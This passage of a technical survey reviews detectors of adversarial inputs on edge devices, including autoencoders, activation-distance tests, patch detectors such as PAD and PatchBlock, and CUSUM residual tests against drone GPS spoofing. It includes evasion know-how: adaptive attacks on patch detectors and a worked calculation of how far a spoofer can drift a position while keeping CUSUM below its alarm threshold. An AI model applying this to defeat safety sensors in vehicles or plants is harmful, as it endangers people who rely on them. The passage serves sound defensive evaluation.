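The assumption is that the autoencoder has learned the patterns that normal inputs follow, and that it will reconstruct adversarial inputs poorly because they depart from those patterns. *MagNet* (2017) introduced a well-known version for images. Computing the reconstruction error requires one run of the autoencoder and none of the protected model. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that MagNet can also compare the model's predictions for the input and its reconstruction, which adds a second run of the model.

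Reconstruction error is least effective at detecting adversarial inputs that stay close to normal ones, because the error shrinks as the inputs get closer, as *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) points out. Comparing the model's predictions for x and A(x) helps, because the predictions can differ sharply even when the two images look alike. Choosing at random among several autoencoders also makes the attacker's task harder, since the input must then pass all of them, but each extra autoencoder takes up memory on an edge device.

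Xu and colleagues compared MagNet and feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.4%, MagNet caught 92% of the adversarial images and feature squeezing caught 69%. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.3%, MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing caught 61%. They also noted that every stage of MagNet has a usable gradient, which makes it easy to attack for someone who knows its parameters.

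### Distance and density among the activations

The activations in a late layer usually form clusters, one for each class. An adversarial example has to end up on the wrong side of a boundary between classes, but it may not land where inputs of its new class normally fall. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance:

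d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations for the current input, μ is the average list for one class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations normally vary, both individually and together. The detector calculates d² for every class and flags the input if the smallest value is above the threshold.

This distance differs from ordinary distance because it divides by the normal variation. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 in the first activation adds 0.5² / 1² = 0.25 to d², while the same deviation in the second adds 0.5² / 0.1² = 25.

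Lee and colleagues use a single covariance matrix for all classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that there are usually too few examples of each class to estimate a separate matrix reliably. On a small device, sharing the matrix also saves memory.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, don't assume that the clusters have any particular shape. Their method, kernel density estimation, keeps the activations hᵢ of the training examples and adds up how close the new input is to each example of the predicted class:

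K(h) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A low total means few normal inputs of that class produce similar activations, so the detector flags the input.

The two methods require the device to store very different amounts of data. The table gives the sizes for a layer with 64 activations and a model with 10 classes, at 4 bytes per number.

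| Method | Numbers to store | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, shared matrix | 10 × 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,736 | 19 KB |
| Distance, one matrix per class | 10 × 64 + 10 × 64 × 64 = 41,600 | 166 KB |
| Density, 10,000 stored examples | 10,000 × 64 = 640,000 | 2.6 MB |

The three microcontrollers described earlier have 340 KB to 1 MB of memory, so the density method doesn't fit on any of them. Storing each number in one byte would shrink it to 640 KB, which would still leave little room for the protected model on the largest board. The distance method needs little memory only when the layer is narrow, because its matrix grows with the square of the number of activations. With 512 activations, the method would need about 1.1 MB.

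The 19 KB version is also weaker than the full method behind the best published results. Lee and colleagues report that the full method caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images. A rival method caught 82.9%. The full method combines distances from several layers, each with its own averages and matrix. It also shifts every input slightly to reduce its distance, which requires a gradient calculation that software for small devices often leaves out.

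These additions made a large difference in a separate test with photographs of house numbers, which the CIFAR-10 model was not trained on. The basic distance detected 54.5% of the photographs, and the version with both additions detected 96.4%. These images were harmless, so the gap might be different for adversarial ones.

Distance and density detectors both fail when an adversarial input produces activations that lie among normal ones. Feinman and colleagues expected this for examples very close to the normal region of the wrong class, so they added a measure of the model's uncertainty. That measure requires running the model 50 times with random parts switched off, which uses a lot of energy for a battery-powered device. With density and uncertainty combined, a random adversarial MNIST image had a 92.6% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one.

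Their own plots show that an attacker can improve the odds by running an iterative attack for longer. As the attack continued, the density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, so the example looked more typical of its false label. Carlini and Wagner defeated the density detector, along with nine others, in 2017. Warren He and colleagues then found that it could fail even when the attacker targeted a different detector. Of the examples they designed to pass two unrelated detectors, 96% and 92% also passed this one.

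### A detector for car keys

Some cars use ultra-wideband radio to locate a digital key before they unlock. Sensors in and around the car record the arrival of a very short radio pulse and its echoes as a trace called the channel impulse response. A neural network estimates the key's position from these traces. If an attacker could change its output from "left" to "driver seat", the car might treat a key on the pavement as if it were inside.

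Kolli, Mirza and colleagues presented a detector for such a network in *Test-time Adversarial Detection and Robustness for Localizing Humans Using Ultra Wide Band*, a 2023 paper at the signal-processing conference EUSIPCO. The network's input is six traces of 1,024 values each, from four sensors around the car and two inside it. Its output is one of six positions: front, back, left, right, driver seat or back seat.

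The detector reads the activations just after the normalisation layers, which rescale the input near the start of the network. It calculates them twice, once with the layers as trained and once with their momentum set to zero. Momentum controls how much weight a normalisation layer gives to averages from earlier data. The distance α between the two results stays near zero for inputs like those in training and grows when the input is unusual. The method is therefore closer to feature squeezing than to measuring the distance to a class centre, but it changes the processing instead of the input.

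The distance also feeds a confidence score. If yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to position i, then

β = maxᵢ exp(yᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / α)

The detector accepts an input only if α is below 0.2 and β is above 0.98. If the network is completely certain of one position, β is 99.98% when α = 0.1 and 20% when α = 5, which is barely better than a guess among six positions. By this formula, β can exceed 0.98 only when α is below about 0.18, so the confidence test makes the distance test redundant.

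Kolli and colleagues tested three gradient attacks at 15 strengths, and the detector was right 98% to 99% of the time at every strength. At the lowest strength, zero, the inputs were unaltered, so the false positive rate was about 2%. The network and its defence together take up 162 KB, less than half the memory of the smallest of the three microcontrollers.

The evidence behind these figures is thin. The dataset has 461 recordings, 230 of them used for testing, so a 2% false positive rate means about five recordings. The attacks also look badly tuned. The fast gradient sign method cut the undefended network's accuracy from 93% to 6%, but projected gradient descent only cut it to 75%. Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient step, so with well-chosen steps it should do at least as much damage as the single-step method. None of the three attacks tried to keep α small, as an adaptive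 attacker would.

### Industrial measurements

Detection methods that work on photographs can fail on tables of sensor readings. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on records from electric-vehicle charging stations and on sensor data from a simulated clean room. The protected models were six fault monitors, which look for equipment failures, theft or poor air quality. The attacker prepared inputs on a surrogate model and relied on them transferring to the monitors.

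Meskini and colleagues rated the detectors by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, with 1 being perfect. Squeezing, which rounded each reading to one of 16 levels, scored at most 0.17 on the charging data. On the clean-room data, it scored from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on the protected model. Reconstruction error scored 0.28 to 0.36, and an isolation forest scored 0.33 to 0.42. Meskini and colleagues left purely statistical detectors out of their main comparison, partly because of sensor drift.

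Squeezing also requires the model to give unattacked inputs the same answer after rounding, and here it often didn't. Rounding the charging data reduced the fault monitors' own F1 scores to between 0.26 and 0.28, from roughly 0.75 to 0.9 for most of them. Rounding does little harm to a photograph because many neighbouring pixels carry similar information, but a charging record has only six values, and rounding one can move the record across the line between normal and faulty.

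A supervised detector worked much better. Meskini and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on normal and adversarial records, and it scored 0.93 to 0.95 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data, including on attacks it had not been trained on. But all of these attacks were gradient methods prepared on the same kind of surrogate, so the unfamiliar ones closely resembled those in training. The attacker also did not know about the detector, so did not try to evade it.

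## Detectors that look for adversarial patches in camera images

Most detectors for adversarial patches search the image region by region. Many also black out, blur or repaint suspicious regions before passing the image to the protected model, so the device can keep working during an attack. This repair can leave enough of the patch for the attack to succeed, or it can erase a harmless object or person that the model needed to detect.

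### PatchBlock

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a repairing detector for edge devices. The detector runs on the main processor while the protected model runs on the graphics processor, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

The software starts by sliding a window 50 pixels wide across the image and cutting out a piece at each stop. It then measures how much each window has in common with its neighbours, using mutual information:

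I(P; N) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of pixel pairs with brightness a in the window P and brightness b in the neighbouring area N, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares of pixels with those brightnesses in P and N respectively. If half the pixels in each area are black and half are white, the mutual information is 1 bit when the paired pixels always match and 0 when they are unrelated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high values where a window overlapped a patch. An earlier version compared each window with the whole image, and using the neighbouring area instead cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

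An isolation forest then picks out the unusual windows. The ordinary version cuts the data at random values, but PatchBlock searches for the cut v with the highest separation:

S(v) = |mean(left) − mean(right)| · Var(all) / (Var(left) + Var(right))

A good cut leaves two tight groups that are far apart, so the forest needs fewer cuts to isolate an outlier. At the recommended setting, about 1% of the windows go on to the repair stage.

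The repair uses singular value decomposition, which writes a window M as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and the patterns are ordered by their weights σ, largest first. PatchBlock keeps the patterns with the largest weights, which hold 85% to 90% of the information, and drops the rest. This flattens fine detail but preserves coarse shapes, so a patch made of a few smooth shapes might survive.

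PatchBlock alters part of every image, attacked or not, because the forest selects a share of the windows instead of applying a fixed threshold. It therefore has no false positive rate in the usual sense, and any harm from unnecessary repairs would appear as lower accuracy on clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call that loss minimal, but their tables give accuracy on clean images only for models without PatchBlock.

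With a standard patch in the picture, the image classifier ResNet-50 was right about 3% of the time, compared with 79% on clean images. PatchBlock restored most of the difference:

| Computer | Accuracy under attack with PatchBlock | PatchBlock, time per image | ResNet-50, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 68.7% | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |
| Jetson Orin | 68.0% | 0.20 s | 0.06 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 66.0% | 0.32 s | 0.07 s |

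PatchBlock also raised YOLOv4's average precision in detecting people from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA, a standard set of street photographs, and from 17.07% to 100% on a second dataset, CASIA. These figures may come from very few examples, because the first three match the fractions 2/14, 13/14 and 7/41.

The times in the table are for images of 224 × 224 pixels. At 416 × 416 pixels, the size used for detecting people, PatchBlock needed 1.38 seconds per image on the Orin Nano. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. Running PatchBlock and the image model on separate processors doesn't remove the delay, and the slower of the two still limits the frame rate. On the Orin Nano, PatchBlock took about three to four times as long on the smaller images as the three classifiers tested, which needed 0.07 to 0.11 seconds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process images in batches of two to four,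 which raises the frame rate only if the main processor has idle cores.

PatchBlock's threat model assumes an attacker who knows both the protected model and the defence. However, all three attacks used in the tests are standard ones that take no account of the defence, so the results apply to a zero-knowledge attacker.

### Eleven defences on the same images

Patch detectors are hard to compare when each team picks its own patches, models and settings. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They made 94 patches using 13 attacks against 11 object-finding models, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. The attacker had white-box access to the protected model.

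Two of the defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof that covers patches of limited number and size. The table shows how the other nine performed against patches that hide people, averaged over the 11 models.

| Detector | What it looks for | Average precision under attack | Average precision on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | 92.7% | |
| NutNet | Regions that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly | 76.5% | 89.4% | 0.07 s |
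| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 91.4% | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training images | 75.9% | 92.7% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 86.6% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class of object | 63.1% | 92.7% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Outlines of patches like those in its training images | 60.9% | 92.7% | 0.04 s |
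| Jedi | Regions with unpredictable pixel values | 58.9% | 87.9% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations inside the model | 56.7% | 91.0% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | Regions that an image-generating model marks as patches | 56.2% | 86.6% | 12 s |

On these figures, NutNet looks like the best choice for an edge device because it is fast and accurate. However, it sometimes mistakes background for a patch, which lowers performance on clean images by about three points.

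Patch detectors can rank differently on a different test. *AntiStyler* (2026) compared several of the same detectors on photographs containing many kinds of objects. One standard patch reduced the Faster R-CNN model's average precision from 51.6% to 16.6%. NutNet raised it only to 21.4%. PAD raised it to 27.2% but cut average precision on clean images to 39.8%. The new AntiStyler method reached 32.5% on patched images, recovering less than half of the lost precision. It did not affect precision on clean images, and it added about 50 milliseconds per image.

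Patches can also make a model detect people who aren't there. PAD and NutNet removed every false person in the benchmark's test of this attack. Adyolo slightly increased the attack's effect on most of the models, because it often labelled the patch as a person.

### Finding the patch and saving the decision

Researchers often judge a patch detector by how accurately it locates the patch. The usual measure divides the area that the detector's mask shares with the patch by the total area that the two cover together. NAPGuard did best on this measure in the benchmark, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

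The measure penalizes a mask both for covering harmless background and for missing part of the patch. A mask that covers the whole patch plus three times as much background scores 25%, although it removes the attack completely. A mask that covers 60% of the patch and nothing else scores 60%, although the remaining 40% may still fool the model. PAD's masks resemble the oversized one. Against one common attack, PAD's location score was 24%, yet it raised average precision from 37% to 74%.

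Patch size has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues found that detectors located large patches more accurately than small ones but were worse at restoring the model's answers when the patches were large, probably because blacking out a large patch also blacks out much of the person wearing it.

### Natural-looking patches

Early patches looked like coloured noise. Attackers can now use an image generator to search for patches that fool the model but look like ordinary pictures, for example of a dog. These natural-looking patches are less effective. In one comparison without any defence, the model's average precision was 71% and 73% against two types of dog patch, and between 34% and 44% against three less natural types.

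Natural-looking patches are also harder to remove. NAPGuard raised the benchmark score by 43 points against a standard patch but by only 3 against a dog patch made with a diffusion model, partly because the dog patch did less damage to begin with. If the clean score of 92.7% is the ceiling, NAPGuard recovered about 76% of the loss from the standard patch and 13% of the loss from the dog patch. PAD recovered similar shares of both, 66% and 62%. In the tests reported in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), SAC located every noise patch but fewer than 2% of the patches for five of six natural-looking designs. PAD located between 31% and 81%, depending on the design.

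Several earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches escape detection because they have less high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference between natural-looking and standard patches. They propose instead that natural-looking patches lie outside the range of the detectors' training examples. To test this, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and covariances of a neural network's activations for two sets of images. Among patches made to fool Faster R-CNN, the distance between two standard types was 57, while the distances from one of those types to the two types of natural-looking dog patch were 149 and 155.

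One exception supports this explanation. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that one type of unnatural-looking patch, when made for the YOLOv2 model, was also far from the others and also got past NAPGuard and Adyolo. Patches apparently evade these detectors because they differ from the patches used in training, whether or not they look natural.

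If so, training on more varied patches should help, and it did. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on part of their collection, its average precision on a type of patch they had left out rose from 4% to 71%. Adyolo improved only from 18% to 22% on the same patches. But attackers can respond with new patches, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) found that repeatedly hardened models recover only partly against the next generation.

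### Printed patches and printed clothes

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patch and took 540 photos of them with a phone, from up to 9 metres away and under five levels of light. Detectors that had done well on digital images generally did well on these photos too. Their average precision was 30% to 50% lower when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera directly than at other angles. Brighter light helped the detectors, and distance weakened the attacks.

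Surprisingly, PAD now did worse than several detectors it had beaten on digital images. It still found the patches, but it often also mistook people for patches and erased them. Jing and colleagues had better results with printed patches, where PAD reduced the attack's success rate to 2.27% on a public set of photographs in which patches make false objects appear. Erasing too much does little harm in that test, because the aim is to remove a false object.

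An attacker can also cover a person's clothes with an adversarial pattern instead of using a small patch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed one on a whole shirt and pair of trousers. They optimised it against three versions of Faster R-CNN: undefended, trained to resist small changes, and with a filter on its activations. Two people wore the clothes while turning in front of a camera. The undefended model missed the wearer in 96% of frames. With each of nine defences added, it missed the wearer in 65% to 98% of frames.

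With SAC or NAPGuard, failure rates were identical to those of the undefended model, even though the pattern's designers had not optimised it against either defence. A detector trained to find a small square on a person's chest may miss a pattern that covers the whole body, and an attacker can exploit that without studying the detector.

### Attackers who know the detector

For the adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. They repeated the original researchers' adaptive attack where one existed. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, they added the detector's output to the attacker's loss, so that the search favoured patches that both fooled the model and escaped detection. For LGS, which looks for sharp changes between pixels, they rewarded smooth patches.

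SAC was easy to bypass, and PAD held up best. Zmask and Jedi were also fairly resistant. Their resistance is real because each looks for a property that helps a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses that property also weakens the patch. *SpaNN* (2025) found the same effect with another detector. As the patches became better at evading it, their effect on the protected model fell faster than the detector's true positive rate.

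PAD's resistance is harder to interpret. Its software makes two maps of the image. One shows the mutual information between neighbouring windows. The other shows how much each region changes when the image is recompressed as a JPEG at several quality levels, since a pasted-in patch often reacts differently from the photograph around it. The software averages the two maps and marks the area with the highest fifth of the values. A large general-purpose model called SAM then outlines every object and surface in the image, and PAD blacks out any outlined region that lies more than half inside the marked area.

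Zheng and colleagues write that PAD survived because SAM is complex and because PAD relies on differences in meaning between a patch and its surroundings, both of which make it difficult to optimise the patch by following gradients. They couldn't trace gradients through SAM, so they attacked PAD indirectly, by requiring the patch to match its surroundings. This was a weaker test than NAPGuard and Adyolo faced. If an attack fails for lack of a usable gradient, another attack might still succeed, and testers have often mistaken hidden gradients for robustness.

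An attacker could also try to keep the marked area below half of each outlined region. SAM only draws the outlines, and the decision to erase a region depends on the two maps, which are computed without a neural network. The search that MohajerAnsari and colleagues used needs only confidence scores, not gradients. If each query included PAD and took 30 seconds, the search's typical 1,080 queries per image would take nine hours. That would slow an attacker down but not stop one with several computers.

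PAD also withstood the indirect attack, which targeted the differences it measures, and this is some evidence of real strength. But the recompression map depends partly on the patch and the photograph having different origins. Jing and colleagues note that this difference fades when one camera photographs a printed patch along with the rest of the scene, so PAD may be easier to evade with a printed patch than in a digital test. A convincing test would attack PAD using a score-only search or a surrogate for SAM with usable gradients, then check whether the patches that evade PAD still fool the model.

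It's also unclear what the mutual information map measures. PAD argues that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, whereas PatchBlock reports unusually high values for patches. Yet PAD's published formulas also mark the highest values. Estimation error could explain this. Two windows of unrelated noise, each with 2,500 pixels and 256 brightness levels, have a true mutual information of 0, but the plain formula gives about 4.6 bits because there are too few pixels to fill the 65,536 possible pairs. A blank wall would score close to 0. If the map mainly responds to busy texture, that might help explain why PAD erases people in patterned clothes.

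### Speed against resistance

PAD takes about 30 seconds to check one image, and in that time a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 900. *AntiStyler* measured an even longer time for PAD, 55 seconds per image, compared with 0.08 seconds for SAC and 0.05 for NutNet. These times include the 0.04 seconds that the protected model itself takes. Computing mutual information takes up much of PAD's time. A detector such as Jedi, which measures how unpredictable one window is, counts 256 brightness levels, while PAD must count pairs of levels. PAD is too slow to protect a vehicle that has to brake, but it could still check stored pictures after an incident or an occasional frame from a camera that watches a fixed scene.

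SAC and Adyolo add little delay, but they recognise patches by their resemblance to training examples, which an attacker can measure and reduce. Zmask is moderately fast and somewhat resistant to adaptive attacks, but it restored less average precision than most of the other detectors and needs access to the model's activations. PatchBlock uses one of PAD's two signals, with much less computation. Nobody has published an adaptive attack on PatchBlock, so it is unknown whether it shares any of PAD's resistance.

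*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tries to resist attacks by pairing a simpler detector with a model that is harder to fool. A wavelet transform separates the image into details of different sizes, from single pixels to large blocks of colour. The detector blurs every region where details of any size are stronger than the threshold for that size. The threshold doubles with each step up in size because the transform doubles the brightness values at each step.

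An attacker can lower the pattern's contrast to stay below the threshold, but can then make only small changes to the image. To handle these, the researchers used an existing model already trained with small adversarial changes. Against attacks designed with the defence in mind, the combination improved average precision by 21.73% over earlier methods. The transform needs only a few operations per pixel, and *AdROD* (2026) notes that this kind of training adds no delay when the model runs.

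## Detectors that check readings against the past and against other sensors

Patch detectors examine one image at a time, but most sensors produce a stream of readings of something that changes in a regular way. A reading that looks ordinary by itself may not fit the readings around it. If a room thermometer reads 20°C and then 30°C a second later, something is wrong, although both temperatures are plausible. A detector can catch this by predicting each reading and checking how far the actual reading is from the prediction.

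### Residual tests

If y(t) is the reading at time t and ŷ(t) is the prediction, the residual is

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

The prediction can come from past readings alone. An autoregressive model, for example, multiplies each of the last few readings by a fixed weight and adds the results. A physical model can also use the commands that the device has given. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, predicted the level in a water tank one second ahead with

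ĥ(t+1) = h(t) + (Q_in − Q_out) / A

where h is the level, Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out per second, and A is the area of the tank's base. If the controller has closed the inlet and the reported level keeps rising, the residual grows.

The simplest test looks at one reading at a time and raises an alarm when |r(t)| > τ. Drones often use a version that allows for uncertainty. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, describe the check in PX4, a widely used autopilot program:

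T = r² / (V · G²)

V is the variance the software predicts for the residual, and G is a setting. The software treats a GPS reading as abnormal when T exceeds 1, so with G = 3 it accepts residuals of up to three standard deviations.

For sensors that report several numbers at once, a chi-squared test combines the scaled residuals into one squared distance, much as Lee and colleagues did with a model's activations. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses this test in a drone simulation, with the threshold set so that 5% of normal readings exceed it. At the simulation's ten steps a second, each sensor would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. Even so, an attacker could shift the simulated lidar position by about 2.5 metres along one axis in a single reading without exceeding the threshold of 7.81, because the position noise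 has a standard deviation of 0.9 metres (√7.81 × 0.9 ≈ 2.5). Uncertainty in the prediction allows an even larger shift.

A cumulative test, known as CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. Suppose b is 0.05 metres, τ is 2 metres and every residual is 0.15 metres. S grows by 0.1 metres per reading and passes τ at the 21st reading, about two seconds into the attack at ten readings a second. A single-reading test with a threshold of 0.5 metres would never detect this attack.

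The allowance b is the error that the test ignores at each reading. It must be larger than the average residual in normal operation, or S will climb until it causes a false alarm. But a large b also hides small, persistent errors. The threshold τ is how much excess error can build up before the alarm goes off. A high τ prevents false alarms from short disturbances such as gusts of wind, but it also delays true alarms, because a steady residual r needs about τ / (r − b) readings to reach τ.

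Urbina and colleagues compared both tests in a room-sized water treatment plant, where a pump adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05. They set each test to a false alarm probability of 1%. When they faked high pH readings so that the pump kept running, both tests raised the alarm. When they kept the pump running while its reported status was off, only the cumulative test raised the alarm.

These tests suit the smallest devices. The cumulative test stores only one number, S, besides what the predictor needs, and Benmachiche and colleagues report that simple statistical detectors run in less than 10 KB of memory.

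### An impostor thermometer

A neural network can replace the hand-made predictor. In *SIDE*, Birhan (2026) reports using one in a 2022 experiment to detect an impostor that sends its own readings under a genuine sensor's name. The network has three LSTM layers, which carry information from one reading to the next, followed by two ordinary layers. Birhan trained it on 20,000 readings, taken once a second from an indoor thermometer, to predict each reading from the ones before it. The records no longer show how many earlier readings it used, but Birhan cut 3,600 test readings into 3,569 windows, which implies about 30.

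The detector flags a window when its mean absolute error e satisfies

e > μ + 6s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that error on genuine data. The impostor was a second thermometer in a hotter place outdoors. The detector judged 99.98% of windows correctly, or 98.2% when the network's weights were compressed to 8 bits, and it flagged the change at the point where the data switched from one sensor to the other.

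The task was very easy, as Birhan acknowledges. The impostor's readings averaged 47.8°C, compared with 36.9°C for the genuine sensor, and never fell below 43.46°C. A fixed limit of 43°C, six standard deviations above the genuine average, would have caught every impostor reading without any network. Birhan also chose the factor of six after looking at the errors on both sets of test data. The records don't show whether the accuracy covers genuine windows, so the false positive rate is unknown.

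The network's predictions stayed several degrees away from the impostor's readings, even when its inputs consisted entirely of those readings. It had apparently learned the room's usual temperature instead of simply following its input. An attacker can't easily shift such a prediction with false readings, but a heatwave could set off the same alarm. An impostor that imitated the room's temperature, or replayed the genuine sensor's old readings, would probably go undetected. Birhan tested neither attack, and the network never ran on the microcontroller it was meant for.

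### Signs of GPS spoofing in a drone's motion

Harrison (2026), in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, reports on a study by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues at East Texas A&M University. The researchers used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone one false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. The researchers kept 22 whole flights for testing. Keeping flights whole matters because neighbouring stretches of one flight look alike, so a model trained on part of a flight can do well on the rest without learning anything general about spoofing.

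The detector classifies short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal based on how fast the drone moves, in what direction and for how long, without using GPS data. The researchers compared eight models. The best had already learned general patterns from large collections of time series, and the researchers trained only a separate classifier on the flight records. Given ten consecutive readings, a model called Chronos scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

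Without GPS data, the detector can't compare the reported position with the drone's movement. It presumably picks up the autopilot's reaction to the false position, such as a sudden correction of course. If so, it would detect large jumps more easily than a slow drift, because the autopilot responds gently to drift. So far, the team has tested the detector only on recordings, not during a flight.

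An earlier study, *Detecting Stealthy GPS Spoofing Attack Against UAVs Using Onboard Sensors* (Finn, Jia and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on slow drift. The researchers simulated 360 flights and attacked two-thirds of them, moving the false positions gradually away from the true ones to avoid an alarm from the navigation software. They trained a set of decision trees on 30 features calculated from the GPS receiver, motion sensors, magnetometer and barometer. The trees classified up to 98.7% of half-second windows correctly, which still means a wrong answer about every 38 seconds. The attack took the navigation software's check into account but not the new detector, so the result describes an attacker with zero knowledge of that detector.

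Learning can also improve the final step, the test on the residuals. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) fed the sequence of residuals to a trained model and reported that it beat CUSUM and several other methods on most measures. But ordinary flights produce large residuals too, so an alarm can show that something is wrong without showing whether an attacker caused it. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) collected 1,396 real flight logs, more than 52 hours in total, containing natural anomalies in altitude, position and the drone's mechanical and electrical parts.

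### How far an attacker can go without an alarm

An attacker who knows b and τ can keep every residual just small enough to avoid an alarm. Suppose a device receives a noise-free position reading ten times a second, with b = 0.05 metres and τ = 2 metres. The predictor adds the device's true movement to the last accepted position, so each residual is the extra error the attacker has introduced with that reading.

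The attacker begins with a jump of 2.05 metres. S rises to 2.05 − 0.05 = 2 metres, which equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it. At every later reading the attacker adds another 0.05 metres. The test subtracts 0.05 metres each time, so S stays at 2. One minute contains 600 readings, and by the end of it the error is

2.05 + 599 × 0.05 = 32 metres

No other sequence lets the attacker add more, because S is always at least the sum of all the |r| − b so far. After n readings without an alarm, the residuals can therefore add up to at most τ + n · b, which is about 1.8 kilometres after an hour. The cumulative test still restricts the attacker much more than a single-reading test. With a single-reading threshold of 0.5 metres, the attacker could add 0.5 metres every time and reach 300 metres in one minute.

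Noise helps the attacker. In the drone simulation, the noise in the satellite positions has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. If the residuals were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their average size would be about 0.48 metres, and b would have to be larger than that. The attacker could then add more than 4.8 metres of error every second. An attacker who replaces the reading also replaces its noise, and so can use the whole allowance.

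That replacement may also be detectable, because no real sensor produces a residual of exactly 0.05 metres 599 times in a row. An abstract in CPS-VO, an online archive of research on computer-controlled physical systems, describes a detector that identifies sensors by the pattern of noise in their residuals. In a water treatment plant, it caught attacks designed to raise no alarm in statistical detectors, and it recognised many sensors with over 90% accuracy. An attacker could copy the noise as well.

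### What an independent reference changes

The error in the example can grow without limit because the attacker also controls the starting point of the next prediction. Suppose the device had a second, exact position estimate that the attacker couldn't influence. Each residual would then equal the total position error. With the same b and τ, the attacker could cause an error of 2.05 metres for one reading, but could sustain only 0.05 metres after that.

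Motion sensors are the closest thing most devices have to such a reference. They measure acceleration, however, and the device must add it up twice to get a position. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres in one minute. Navigation software therefore uses GPS to correct the estimate continually, usually with a Kalman filter:

new estimate = prediction + K · r

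The gain K sets how much weight the filter gives the GPS reading. In a simplified filter that tracks only position and predicts movement perfectly, the undetected error in the estimate is at most K · (τ + n · b). With K = 1, the filter accepts every reading in full, and the limit after one minute is 32 metres. With K = 0.1, it is 3.2 metres, but the filter corrects drift in the motion sensors more slowly. Real filters also use GPS to correct speed, which can make the error grow faster. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how the filter in another common autopilot accepts biased GPS readings and its estimate gradually moves away from the truth.

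With a physical model, false readings must also match what the device's commands should have caused. A more accurate model leaves less room for false readings. In the water treatment plant, a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. When Urbina and colleagues used a linear model, an undetected attacker could reach that level in under three minutes. With their most detailed nonlinear model, it took over five minutes. In a simulated power grid, models that used the control commands limited the attacker's effect to about a tenth of what models based on past readings alone allowed. With either kind of model, an attacker with enough time could still push the plant's pH below 5.

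### Scoring a test by the damage it allows

The true positive rate is no help in comparing tests against this attacker. Every attack stays below the threshold by design, so the rate is always zero. Urbina and colleagues proposed plotting two other quantities:

- The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms. The tester runs the detector on normal data and divides the duration by the number of alarms.
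- The vertical axis shows the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker can cause without an alarm. The tester designs a new attack for each threshold.

Each threshold gives one point on a curve of damage against time between false alarms. The better of two tests allows less damage for the same time between false alarms. This time is also easier to interpret than a false positive rate, whose meaning depends on how often the detector makes a decision.

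The results below come from applying the measure to a single-reading test. They assume ten position readings a second, independent residuals with normally distributed noise of 0.6 metres, and a predictor that restarts from each accepted reading.

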